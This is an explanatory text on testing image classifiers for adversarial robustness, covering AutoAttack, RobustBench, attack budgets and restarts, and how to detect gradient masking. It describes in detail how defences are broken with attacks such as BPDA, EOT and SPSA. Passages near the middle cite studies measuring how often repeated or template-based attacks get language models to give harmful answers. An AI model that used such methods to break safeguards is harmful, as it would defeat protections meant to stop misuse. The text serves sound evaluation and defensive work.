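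On the sign classifier, the ensemble leaves 631 images correctly classified, 21 fewer than 20-step PGD. Measured robust accuracy is therefore 63.1%, and since a verifier has certified 520 images, the true figure lies between 52% and 63.1%. The claim of 60% still stands, but another 32 successful attacks would refute it. The preset settings also make two laboratories less likely to reach different verdicts. If both run AutoAttack at the same ε on the same images, their counts should differ only slightly, due to random numbers.

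### What happened to the published figures

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on models from 35 papers, most of which had appeared at leading conferences. Of 49 models without a random component, 48 scored below their published robust accuracy. The median drop was 3.9 percentage points, but 13 models dropped by more than 10 points and 8 of those by more than 30. They tested nine randomised configurations with modified versions of the ensemble. All nine scored below their published figures, seven by more than 10 points.

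The one exception scored 0.03 points above its published figure. Its creators had tested it with a variant of PGD using 200 steps and 180 restarts, so a plain attack can match the ensemble if the tester runs enough steps and restarts.

The results of the separate attacks show why one attack is not enough. These five models classify CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The figures are robust accuracies in percent at ε = 8/255 or very close to it.

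| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on adversarial examples, with extra images | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Feature scattering | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 | 60.6 |
| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Modified training loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
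| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The model with the modified training loss appears nearly 90% robust if the tester uses only cross-entropy, but it has no robustness. The k-winners-take-all model's output jumps abruptly, which spoils the gradients. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, while Square, which doesn't use gradients, did best. APGD with DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks and was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model. With cross-entropy, the largest gap was 89 points.

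For the model trained on adversarial examples with extra images, all the gradient-based attacks give results within about two points of each other. This is typical of adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. The large drops mostly came from less conventional defences, so a new defence of that kind deserves the most suspicion when a supplier presents it.

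### RobustBench and its leading entries

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set out its rules in *RobustBench*. Under ℓ∞, ε is fixed at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A new entry needs a public paper, and its creators have to share the model so the organisers can run the attacks themselves. If they don't share it, the organisers list the entry as unverified and may remove it.

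The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence:

- models whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero
- models with a random component
- models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image

Croce and colleagues argue that a defence of this sort, unless it comes with a proof, often makes gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an admissible model, so the software prints a warning if Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks. Square is a black-box attack and should break few images that survived those attacks. On the 1,000 sign images, the warning would appear if Square broke more than two further images. The organisers added this rule after testing the k-winners-take-all model, whose robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%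 when they repeated Square with 30 restarts instead of one.

The leaderboard therefore has two columns, one for the AutoAttack result and one for the lowest figure anyone has obtained. In 2026 RobustBench ranked a very large network from 2024 first for CIFAR-10, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the project's documentation, ranked MIMIR Swin-L first for ImageNet, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. The sign classifier's 63.1% cannot be compared with either model's robust accuracy, because it comes from different images and, in the case of CIFAR-10, a different ε.

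Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ leaderboard, none of them newer than 2024. By comparing robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, Bunzel estimated that robust models lose an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. A supplier who reports only robust accuracy leaves out this loss.

Bunzel names a different CIFAR-10 model as the most robust, which adds a component called MeanSparse to the leading network. It has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but a tailored attack has since reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the network it was built on. Tailored attacks have also reduced the robust accuracy of two other entries.

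| Added component | Base model alone | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases, AutoAttack showed an improvement that disappeared under a better attack. The attack on the Neural ODE model was fairly simple. It included adversarial examples made on the base model, which also fooled the version with the added block.

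Apart from these three and the k-winners-take-all model, no CIFAR-10 entry has a best known figure more than 0.4 points below its AutoAttack score. That is a good record, but most entries have the same number in both columns, and for many this may only mean that nobody has published a tailored attack.

### What a fixed ensemble misses

The types of model that RobustBench excludes are a good guide to where AutoAttack is unreliable, and a commercial product may well be one of them.

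Rounding is the simplest case of a zero gradient. If a preprocessing step reduces every colour value to one of eight levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its level the same. The computed slope is then zero, so APGD and FAB have no direction to follow. That leaves only Square, which doesn't use gradients, and attacks of that kind are generally weaker. An expert can get around this by treating the rounding as a smooth function in the gradient calculation only. This technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, lowered the MeanSparse figures. The expert has to choose a suitable smooth function for each defence, which is why Croce and colleagues say the method can hardly be standardised.

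With a randomised model, the same image can get a different label each time, so the meaning of robust accuracy changes, and a gradient computed from one run may be useless in the next. For three of the nine randomised configurations, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step and dropped FAB, because it returns points close to the boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct label. The other six belong to the JEM family of models. Croce and Hein attacked one JEM version without averaging, because randomness has little influence on it, and reused the adversarial examples on the others. They consider AutoAttack suitable for randomised defences with these changes, and the robust accuracies they measured were all lower than the published ones. In later work, Croce and colleagues still keep such models off the leaderboard, because averaging gradients is not always sufficient.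 The more cautious position is better for a conformity test, because a lower result shows that the published figure was too high but is little evidence that the new figure is right.

Some defences run an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it, for example to search for a cleaned-up version. Computing a gradient through hundreds of these steps takes a great deal of computation or fails outright. Testers usually have to write loss functions by hand for each such defence.

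Detectors cause a different problem, because all the losses in AutoAttack are computed from the label scores and none measures whether an image gets past a detector. Suppose the ensemble finds an image of a stop sign that the classifier labels as a speed limit, and the detector rejects it. Under a claim that allows rejection, the attack has failed on that image. A slightly different image might fool the classifier and also pass the detector, but AutoAttack's losses don't direct the search toward it, so the rival supplier cannot simply run AutoAttack for the new test.

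The ensemble is also public and fixed, so a team can develop a model against it. A team that runs AutoAttack after every change and keeps the version that scores best will favour real improvements, but also quirks that happen to stop these four attacks. Croce and Hein call their ensemble a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. Croce and colleagues encourage outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, partly to counter such overfitting. An assessor should ask the supplier of the sign classifier whether the development team used AutoAttack to choose between versions. If it did, the 631 surviving images are weaker evidence than the same count from a model that had never been tested on the ensemble.

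## Setting iterations, restarts and the computing budget

AutoAttack's search is limited, so a longer search may break some of the 631 sign images that survived it. Testers usually measure the computation a search uses by counting passes through the network. A forward pass computes the scores and a backward pass computes the slopes, so one step of PGD takes two passes. FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, takes three per step, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). AutoAttack uses about 9,700 passes on an image that survives all four attacks: 2,000 for APGD, 2,700 for FAB and 5,000 for Square.

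Suppose the tester runs PGD on the sign images with a step size of 1/255, always starting from the original image, and counts the survivors as the number of steps grows.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images still classified correctly | 893 | 801 | 688 | 659 | 652 | 650 | 650 |

The curve falls steeply and then flattens. The flat stretch means that PGD has stopped finding adversarial examples at these settings, but other attacks may still find some. AutoAttack left only 631 of the same images correctly classified, so an estimate of about 65% robust accuracy based on the PGD curve alone would be too high.

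### Enough steps to reach the edge

N steps of size α can change a value by at most N × α. If that is less than ε, an attack that starts from the original image cannot reach the edge of the allowed set, so in effect it tests a smaller ε. For example, twenty steps of 0.1/255 can change a value by at most 2/255, which is half the limit in the sign claim.

The edge matters because the strongest changes often lie there. On the linear classifier from the previous section, an adversarial example for (0.4, 0.4) exists whenever ε is above 0.2. But with ε = 0.25, 20 PGD steps of 0.005 move each value by only 0.1. This lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4, so the attack fails.

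A random start can increase the number of steps an attack needs. A value that starts at one edge of its range may have to cross to the other, a distance of 2ε, which takes at least 2ε/α steps. For the sign classifier, with ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, that is eight steps. Carlini and colleagues give the same proportions as a rule of thumb, in which the number of steps needed grows with ε and shrinks as the step size grows. A tester who plots accuracy against ε with fixed α and N may therefore be running a weaker search at larger values of ε.

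At ε = 8/255 with steps of 1/255, eight steps are enough to reach the edge of the allowed perturbation only if the search never changes direction. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks on common image datasets to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, and they cite one case that took a million. Larger steps cover the distance sooner but can jump over an adversarial example. The best step size differs between attacks and between defences, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) points out, so it makes sense to try several. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses both ε/4 and ε/10 and pools the results. With its budget of ten steps, a run at ε/10 can only just reach the edge from the original image, and it may fall short from a random start.

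### When a run has nothing left to find

In PGD with a fixed step size, each point depends only on the previous one, so a search that returns to a point it has already visited will repeat the same loop forever. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, stop the search when it enters such a loop. They tested this rule on 12 robust models with a cap of 1,000 steps per image. The measured robust accuracy was identical with and without the rule, and on eight of the models the rule saved at least about 90% of the steps. On two models it saved less than 2%, because most of the surviving images never entered a loop within the cap.

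Successful attacks took a median of only two or three steps on every model. Almost all the computing time goes to images on which the attack fails.

When a run enters a loop, this rule stops only that run. On the classifier with the bend, it would have stopped PGD with steps of 0.15 at the fourth move, even though an adversarial example lay between the two points of the loop. The steps saved are better used to try other starting points, step sizes and losses.

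### The arithmetic of restarts

Suppose one run, from a random starting point, succeeds on a given image with probability p. If the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run independently has a probability p = 0.02 of finding an adversarial example for an image, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 18% with 10 runs and 87% with 100. Reaching 95% takes 149 runs. If 100 runs on an image all fail, p could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. p also depends on the attack as well as the image. If masked gradients stall the attack, p may be zero even on an image that has many adversarial examples, in which case more restarts won't help.

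The value of p also varies widely between images. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran PGD from 10,000 random starting points on individual digit images. For some images, only a few starting points led to a wrong label.

A convergence curve can be misleading when the chance that a run succeeds varies between images. Suppose 50 images all have adversarial examples, but a run succeeds half the time on 30 of them and once in 2,000 attempts on the other 20.

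| Runs per image | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of images broken | 15.0 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 37.9 | 49.9 |

Increasing the number of runs from 10 to 20 breaks 0.1 more images on average, so most testers would see almost no change and stop. Twenty vulnerable images would remain unbroken, and finding nearly all of them takes about 10,000 runs.

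Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove a general version of this for repeated attempts at a set of tasks, including attempts to make language models give harmful answers. On each task, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. But if enough tasks have a success rate per attempt, p, close to zero, the average of this chance over all tasks shrinks only as a power of k, which is far slower.

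In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use 100 attempts per harmful request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. They fit a Beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) to the success probabilities. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

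That would help a tester who can run 100 restarts but not 1,000, but it does not carry over directly to image classifiers. Under a Beta distribution every item has some chance of being successfully attacked, so the predicted robust accuracy approaches zero as the budget grows. On the sign classifier, 520 images are proven to have no adversarial example, so their p is exactly zero. The model would need a separate group for such images, and it is hard to tell from 100 failed runs whether an image without a proof belongs in that group or has p = 0.0005.

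### Two defences that fell to a larger budget

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced a training method that pushes a network to give similar scores to an image and its adversarial version. It reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 16/255 under ℓ∞, against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the released test code on the released model and found that raising PGD from 20 steps to 100 cut accuracy considerably. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The loss around the images was bumpier than for an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps to succeed.

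The defence's creators told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased models, so the fall from 27.9% to 0.6% compares different networks. The fall between 20 and 100 steps compares results on the same network.

Mosbach and colleagues tested two variants of the method that need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of paired unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. No trained models had been released for either variant, so they trained their own and attacked them on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of ε = 0.3. The figures are robust accuracies.

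| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, one run | 200 steps of 0.196, one run | 200 steps of 0.196, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the default settings of the time. Forty steps of 0.01 cover a distance of 0.4, enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from the original image but not enough to cross the full range of 0.6. Better step settings lowered the accuracy of both logit methods by more than 30 points, and restarts removed most of what was left. The adversarially trained network kept far more of its accuracy, but the budget could still decide whether it passes. With a pass mark of 90%, it would pass in the second column and fail in the third.

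More restarts can reveal weaknesses that more steps miss. For a CIFAR-10 model in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, which looks like convergence. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts measured 52.9%. That evaluation used a subset of 1,000 images, so sampling error may account for some of the gap, but a tester who varied only the number of steps would have stopped too soon.

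A larger budget sometimes changes little. *RobustBlack* (2024) quadrupled the budget of two black-box attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet model, and they still succeeded on only 2.56% and 5.24% of images, compared with over 80% on an undefended model at the normal budget. Doldo and colleagues restarted PGD after every loop on seven robust CIFAR models, but this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points. Their PGD figures differed more from AutoAttack's, by up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. On models like these, running a different attack is more useful than repeating the same one many more times.

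### Comparing attacks at equal cost

New attacks often look better than old ones partly because their creators gave them more computing time. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) removed that advantage by limiting every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on ImageNet models. Each attack's score compares its curve of accuracy against ε with the curve produced by taking the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. An attack scores 100% if it matches that smallest change on every image.

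No attack reached 100% on average. The best on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ was targeted APGD, with 97.6%. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than the attacks themselves did. Under ℓ1, which adds up the absolute changes to all values, the original code for APGD scored 90.9% and the version in a popular software library scored 26%. The library ran the attack five times by default instead of once, so restarts used up the passes before the attack had looked for smaller changes. When the total budget is fixed, more restarts leave fewer passes for the rest of the attack.

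A bad implementation may also explain why Doldo and colleagues found that PGD with a fixed step beat APGD on five of seven models, by up to 11 points. On one of those models, they measured 69.35% robust accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% with the same attack and loss in a single run of 100 steps. Doldo and colleagues used a larger budget, which should not make the attack almost eight points weaker, so their setup is a more likely cause than APGD itself.

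In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) build on AttackBench by choosing combinations of attacks for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. They tested 30 models. Raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 passes lowered a model's robust accuracy by at most 0.6 points under ℓ∞, 1.5 points under ℓ2 and 3.2 points under ℓ1, so a budget that is ample for one distance can be too small for another. All their attacks rely on gradients, so these small drops provide little evidence about models that block gradients.

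Small budgets are often enough for ranking models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* compared one restart with five on 20 networks and found almost the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.97. But whether a model passes depends on its measured robustness, not its rank, and a larger budget can push every model below the pass mark without changing their order.

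### What the search would cost an attacker

Security engineers have long rated locks and ciphers by their work factor, the effort needed to break them. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models. They plot attack success against the number of arithmetic operations and find the average computation per request at which half of the attacks have succeeded.

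For one model with 7 billion parameters, a gradient attack needed about 400 trillion operations to reach that point, while an attack that tried ready-made prompt templates needed 23 trillion. A limit on the number of attempts would not reflect this difference. Compared with attacks on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the gradient attack needed 20 times as many operations on the larger model, but the template attack needed only 2.8 times as many. An attacker will choose the attack that needs less computation, so a budget based on the gradient attack would overstate the protection.

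The best attack can also depend on the budget. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, an attack that was weaker than another on the first attempt was stronger by the fifteenth. A tester who relies on a short pilot run can therefore pick the wrong attack for a longer one.

### Choosing where to stop

There are three common ways to decide when a search has gone on long enough.

| Stopping rule | What a second laboratory can repeat | What stays unbounded |
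|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, such as AutoAttack's preset settings | The whole search, apart from random numbers | How many more images a longer search would break |
| Plateau test, such as stopping when double the budget breaks no further image | The rule, although the two laboratories may stop at different points | Images with a tiny p, other kinds of attack, and the cost of the test unless it has a ceiling |
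| An attacker's cost | The amount of computation, if stated in operations or queries | What a richer attacker, or one with a cheaper method, could do |

A fixed budget is the easiest to write into a standard. It should be stated in operations or passes through the network, because a faster machine can search far more in the same number of hours. But the result doesn't show whether the budget was large enough. For example, the test of adversarial logit pairing at the default 20 steps gave a repeatable result that was badly wrong.

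With a plateau test, the number of steps depends on the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the steps and checking that the attack's success rate does not rise. The pre-training example suggests doubling the restarts too, as a separate check. A stalled attack also produces a flat curve, so a plateau is evidence of a sufficient budget only if the attack was working.

Limiting a test to the number of queries an attacker could make is most sensible when each query is expensive or likely to be noticed. Black-box searches can use many queries. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) cites a test that allowed the Square attack 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, or a million queries per image. A service that blocks users after 1,000 queries could reasonably claim robustness within that limit, provided attackers cannot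 pool accounts.

Computing power hardly limits anyone attacking a small white-box classifier. If a pass through the sign classifier takes 100 million operations, a graphics processor that performs 10 trillion a second can do a million passes in ten seconds. Carlini and colleagues similarly think few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The supplier's claim also covers every allowed change, however much computation it takes to find. A budget matched to an attacker's would support a weaker claim, which would have to state the limit.

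Under any of these rules, the test can end early if the model fails. Scionis and colleagues note that extra queries can only lower a measured curve, so a model that already looks too weak at 4,000 passes needs no more testing. A model that still looks robust enough at that point has to be tested with the full budget.

Testers can also divide the iterations unevenly among images. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that giving every image the same number is wasteful, and gives lower priority to the images that are hardest to attack. The attack then succeeds on more images with the same total computation, but low-priority images that it fails to break still count as robust. The test file should therefore record the number of passes used on each image.

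A combination of a fixed minimum, a plateau test and a ceiling seems best for the sign classifier. Before continuing, the supplier and the tester agree on the following plan for the 631 survivors:

1. Run AutoAttack again with twice the steps and twice the queries.
2. Run blocks of 20 restarts of AutoAttack at its preset settings, with new random numbers each time.
3. Stop when a whole block breaks no image, or after 200 restarts.

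The doubled run breaks two images. The first block of restarts breaks another two and the second breaks none, so the search stops with 627 images unbroken and a measured robust accuracy of 62.7%. Refuting the claim would take 28 more adversarial examples. Each unbroken image has gone through about 417,000 passes, 43 times as many as in the first AutoAttack run, and the extra computation has lowered measured robust accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. An image on which each restart has a 2% chance of success would still survive all 40 restarts 45% of the time.

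## Checking whether the attack itself failed

Two runs of AutoAttack and 40 restarts have found no adversarial examples for 627 sign images. This is weak evidence of robustness if something in the classifier stops the attacks from working, because every run would then fail for the same reason, whether or not adversarial examples exist.

When an attack misses adversarial examples that exist, the usual cause is gradient masking, which means the model's gradients are useless to the attack. Masking can also distort scores such as CLEVER, which estimate adversarial distance from sampled gradients. It is sometimes accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marks on voting ballots that were so confident after training that the computer rounded their gradients to zero.

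### Three ways a gradient can fail

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, defines obfuscated gradients as gradient masking caused by the design of a defence, and distinguishes three forms. The linear classifier s = 3x₁ − x₂ can illustrate all three. It gives the input (0.4, 0.4) a score of 0.8. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can change the input to (0.1, 0.7), where the score is −0.4 and the label is wrong.

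Gradients are called shattered when they are missing or incorrect. Suppose the supplier adds a step that rounds each input to the nearest tenth. Both scores stay the same, so the adversarial example still exists, but every slope is now zero and PGD stays where it started. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation gets around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the slopes, but still uses the real rounding for the scores. The slopes are then 3 and −1 again, and three steps of 0.1 lead to (0.1, 0.7). In tests by Athalye and colleagues, using the smooth approximation for the scores as well worked much worse or not at all.

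Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the model. Suppose the score is now:

s = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 · sin(100x₁ + r)

Here r is a new random angle for every query. The added term never moves the score by more than 0.1, so the classifier still labels (0.4, 0.4) reliably. But the slope for x₁ is now 3 + 10 · cos(100x₁ + r), which ranges from −7 to 13 and has the wrong sign about 40% of the time. If the attacker averages the slopes from 100 queries at the same point, a method called Expectation over Transformation, the result is close to 3 and almost always has the right sign.

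Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times. Suppose a clean-up loop moves each input halfway to the nearest tenth, 50 times in a row. The result is practically the same as rounding, but each pass halves the slope, which ends up about 10^15 times too small. A loop that doubled every difference would make it about 10^15 times too large. A stand-in for the whole loop can help here too, or the attacker can search only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged. For example, if a defence replaces each picture with the closest one that an image generator can produce, the attacker can search over the generator's settings, so the slopes don't have to pass through the loop.

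### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The table below shows the results for four of these defences. Its rows are not comparable because the datasets and perturbation limits differ.

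| Defence | Form of masking | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, strongest version | Shattered | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

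Of the other three defences, one that randomly switches off parts of the network had 0% accuracy under attack, and a detector had 5%. Defense-GAN, which was only partly broken, kept 55%. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the robustness claimed for them held up.

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. A network that combined it with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one, so adding the encoding raised measured robustness but lowered actual robustness.

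### Five comparisons with a known answer

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masking, and Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for all of them. Each check compares two results, and the tester knows in advance which should be better. The tester runs these checks on the sign classifier.

| What should happen | Result for the sign classifier | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
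| With no limit on the change, the attack always succeeds | At ε = 1, APGD breaks all 950 images | The search cannot make progress at all |
| Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | FGSM leaves 760 images, PGD 652 | The search gets stuck |
| White-box attacks beat black-box and transferred ones | Square breaks one image that the gradient attacks missed | The gradient points the wrong way |
| A larger ε or a larger attack budget never reduces success | PGD leaves 652 images at 4/255, 318 at 8/255 and 41 at 16/255 | The step size or the loss is unsuitable |
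| Random search finds nothing that the gradient missed | 100,000 random changes to each of 100 survivors cause no errors | The attack misses even easy examples |

With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign, so a success rate below 100% means the attack has failed. Even at ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

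Passing this check is weak evidence that robustness to small changes is real. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, argues that robustness at a small ε is more likely to be real if the model fails consistently at larger ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. Starting from a blank image, an attack with no limit on the size of its changes could produce recognisable features of any class it targeted, so the defence's gradients seemed fine. At ε = 8/255, a better attack still cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

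The tester should make the second and third comparisons image by image, because similar totals can come from different images. PGD broke every image that FGSM broke, as it should. If PGD had missed any of them, the tester would plot the loss against the number of steps for those images and try a smaller step size.

Thermometer encoding failed the third check in its original paper. Adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a healthier result. PGD reduced accuracy to 61.1% and a gradient-free attack reduced it to 64.9%, and the gradient-free attack did better than PGD on relatively few images.

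But the third check is very easy to pass if the black-box attack is bad. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, counts the failure of transferred attacks as one piece of evidence against masking, and leaves the full AutoAttack suite to future work. Transferred attacks can fail for many other reasons, such as a poorly chosen substitute model. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar as possible to the defended model, for instance the same network without the defence.

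The fourth comparison works because any adversarial example within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so a competent attack should do at least as well with the larger limit. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, APGD did worse with a larger limit against one of the ballot classifiers. More steps or restarts should not weaken an attack either. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that adding them barely lowered its model's robust accuracy and takes this as a sign that there was no masking, but a stalled attack would give the same result.

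Random search is the weakest of the five, since random noise rarely produces adversarial examples even on fragile models. Finding one this way would be alarming, but finding none for the sign classifier adds little evidence.

A tester can also check the gradient directly. *DRIFT* (2025) moves an image slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction, measures how much the loss changes, and compares this with the slope the software computed. It reports mismatches mostly between 0.001 and 0.01 and concludes that the gradients are sound. That conclusion holds only if the mismatches are small compared with the slope. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and the median gradient length in that test, 1.67, the slope in a random direction is typically only about 0.004. Unless the reported mismatches are relative errors, they are about as large as the slopes themselves. Even a perfect match shows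 only that the slope is right at that point. On the classifier with the bend, FGSM used exactly the right slopes and still missed the adversarial example.

*Keep It Real* uses a cruder check, replacing one component's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, which suggests the component's real gradient had contributed very little.

### Attacks that need no gradient

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, asked whether the original tests of several defences could have found adversarial examples if there were any. For defences without a usable gradient, they used an attack called SPSA, which estimates slopes from queries:

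1. Choose a random direction v in which every input value moves up or down by the same amount, δ.
2. Compute the loss at x + δv and at x − δv.
3. Divide the difference by 2δ to estimate the slope along v.
4. Average many such estimates, take a step, and project the result back into the allowed set.

SPSA measures how the loss changes over a finite distance, so it can still make progress where flat stretches or small bumps make an ordinary gradient unhelpful. Uesato and colleagues first ran tests similar to the original ones, then ran their own attacks.

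| Defence | Accuracy in the repeated original test | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Guided denoiser | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | 1% | Gradient steps averaged over the randomness |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

Only two of the four broken defences needed a gradient-free attack. The denoiser had looked strong because the original test attacked the classifier alone, then transferred the resulting adversarial examples to the classifier with the denoiser. Attacking the two as one network was enough to break the defence.

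The PixelDefend result is particularly convincing because Athalye and colleagues had reduced the defense's accuracy to 9% at about the same ε with a different method. Against adversarial training, SPSA was slightly weaker than PGD and found adversarial examples that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of the images, as one would expect without gradient masking.

Gradient-free attacks need a lot of computation. The gradient-free check in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* used 40 steps with a batch of 8,192, or more than 300,000 evaluations per image. Carlini and colleagues warn that these attacks also tend to do badly on randomised models, so for such models the tester should first fix the random numbers and confirm that the attack succeeds with them fixed.

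### Looking inside the search

The comparisons so far use only attack results. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead describes a method that records what happens during the search and raises a warning in six situations.

| Indicator | When it raises a warning | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software returns an error | Use a differentiable stand-in |
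| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by an average of 10% or more between an image and its very close neighbours | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point | Keep the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
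| Transfer failure | The result fools a substitute but not the real system | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

Silent success is a programming fault in which an attack finds an adversarial example but doesn't return it. Earlier versions of PGD in the four most used attack libraries returned the last point of the search, even if a previous point had fooled the model. In the original test of the k-winners-take-all defence, the attack found adversarial examples for 23% of the images but discarded them. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that some library attacks still crash under certain conditions, for example because of errors in how they number the labels. If the test script counts an image as robust when the attack crashes, measured robustness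 rises.

Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defences, using 100 images for each. All seven original tests triggered at least one warning. After they repaired the attacks, robust accuracy fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. Neither of the two controls, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, triggered any warning.

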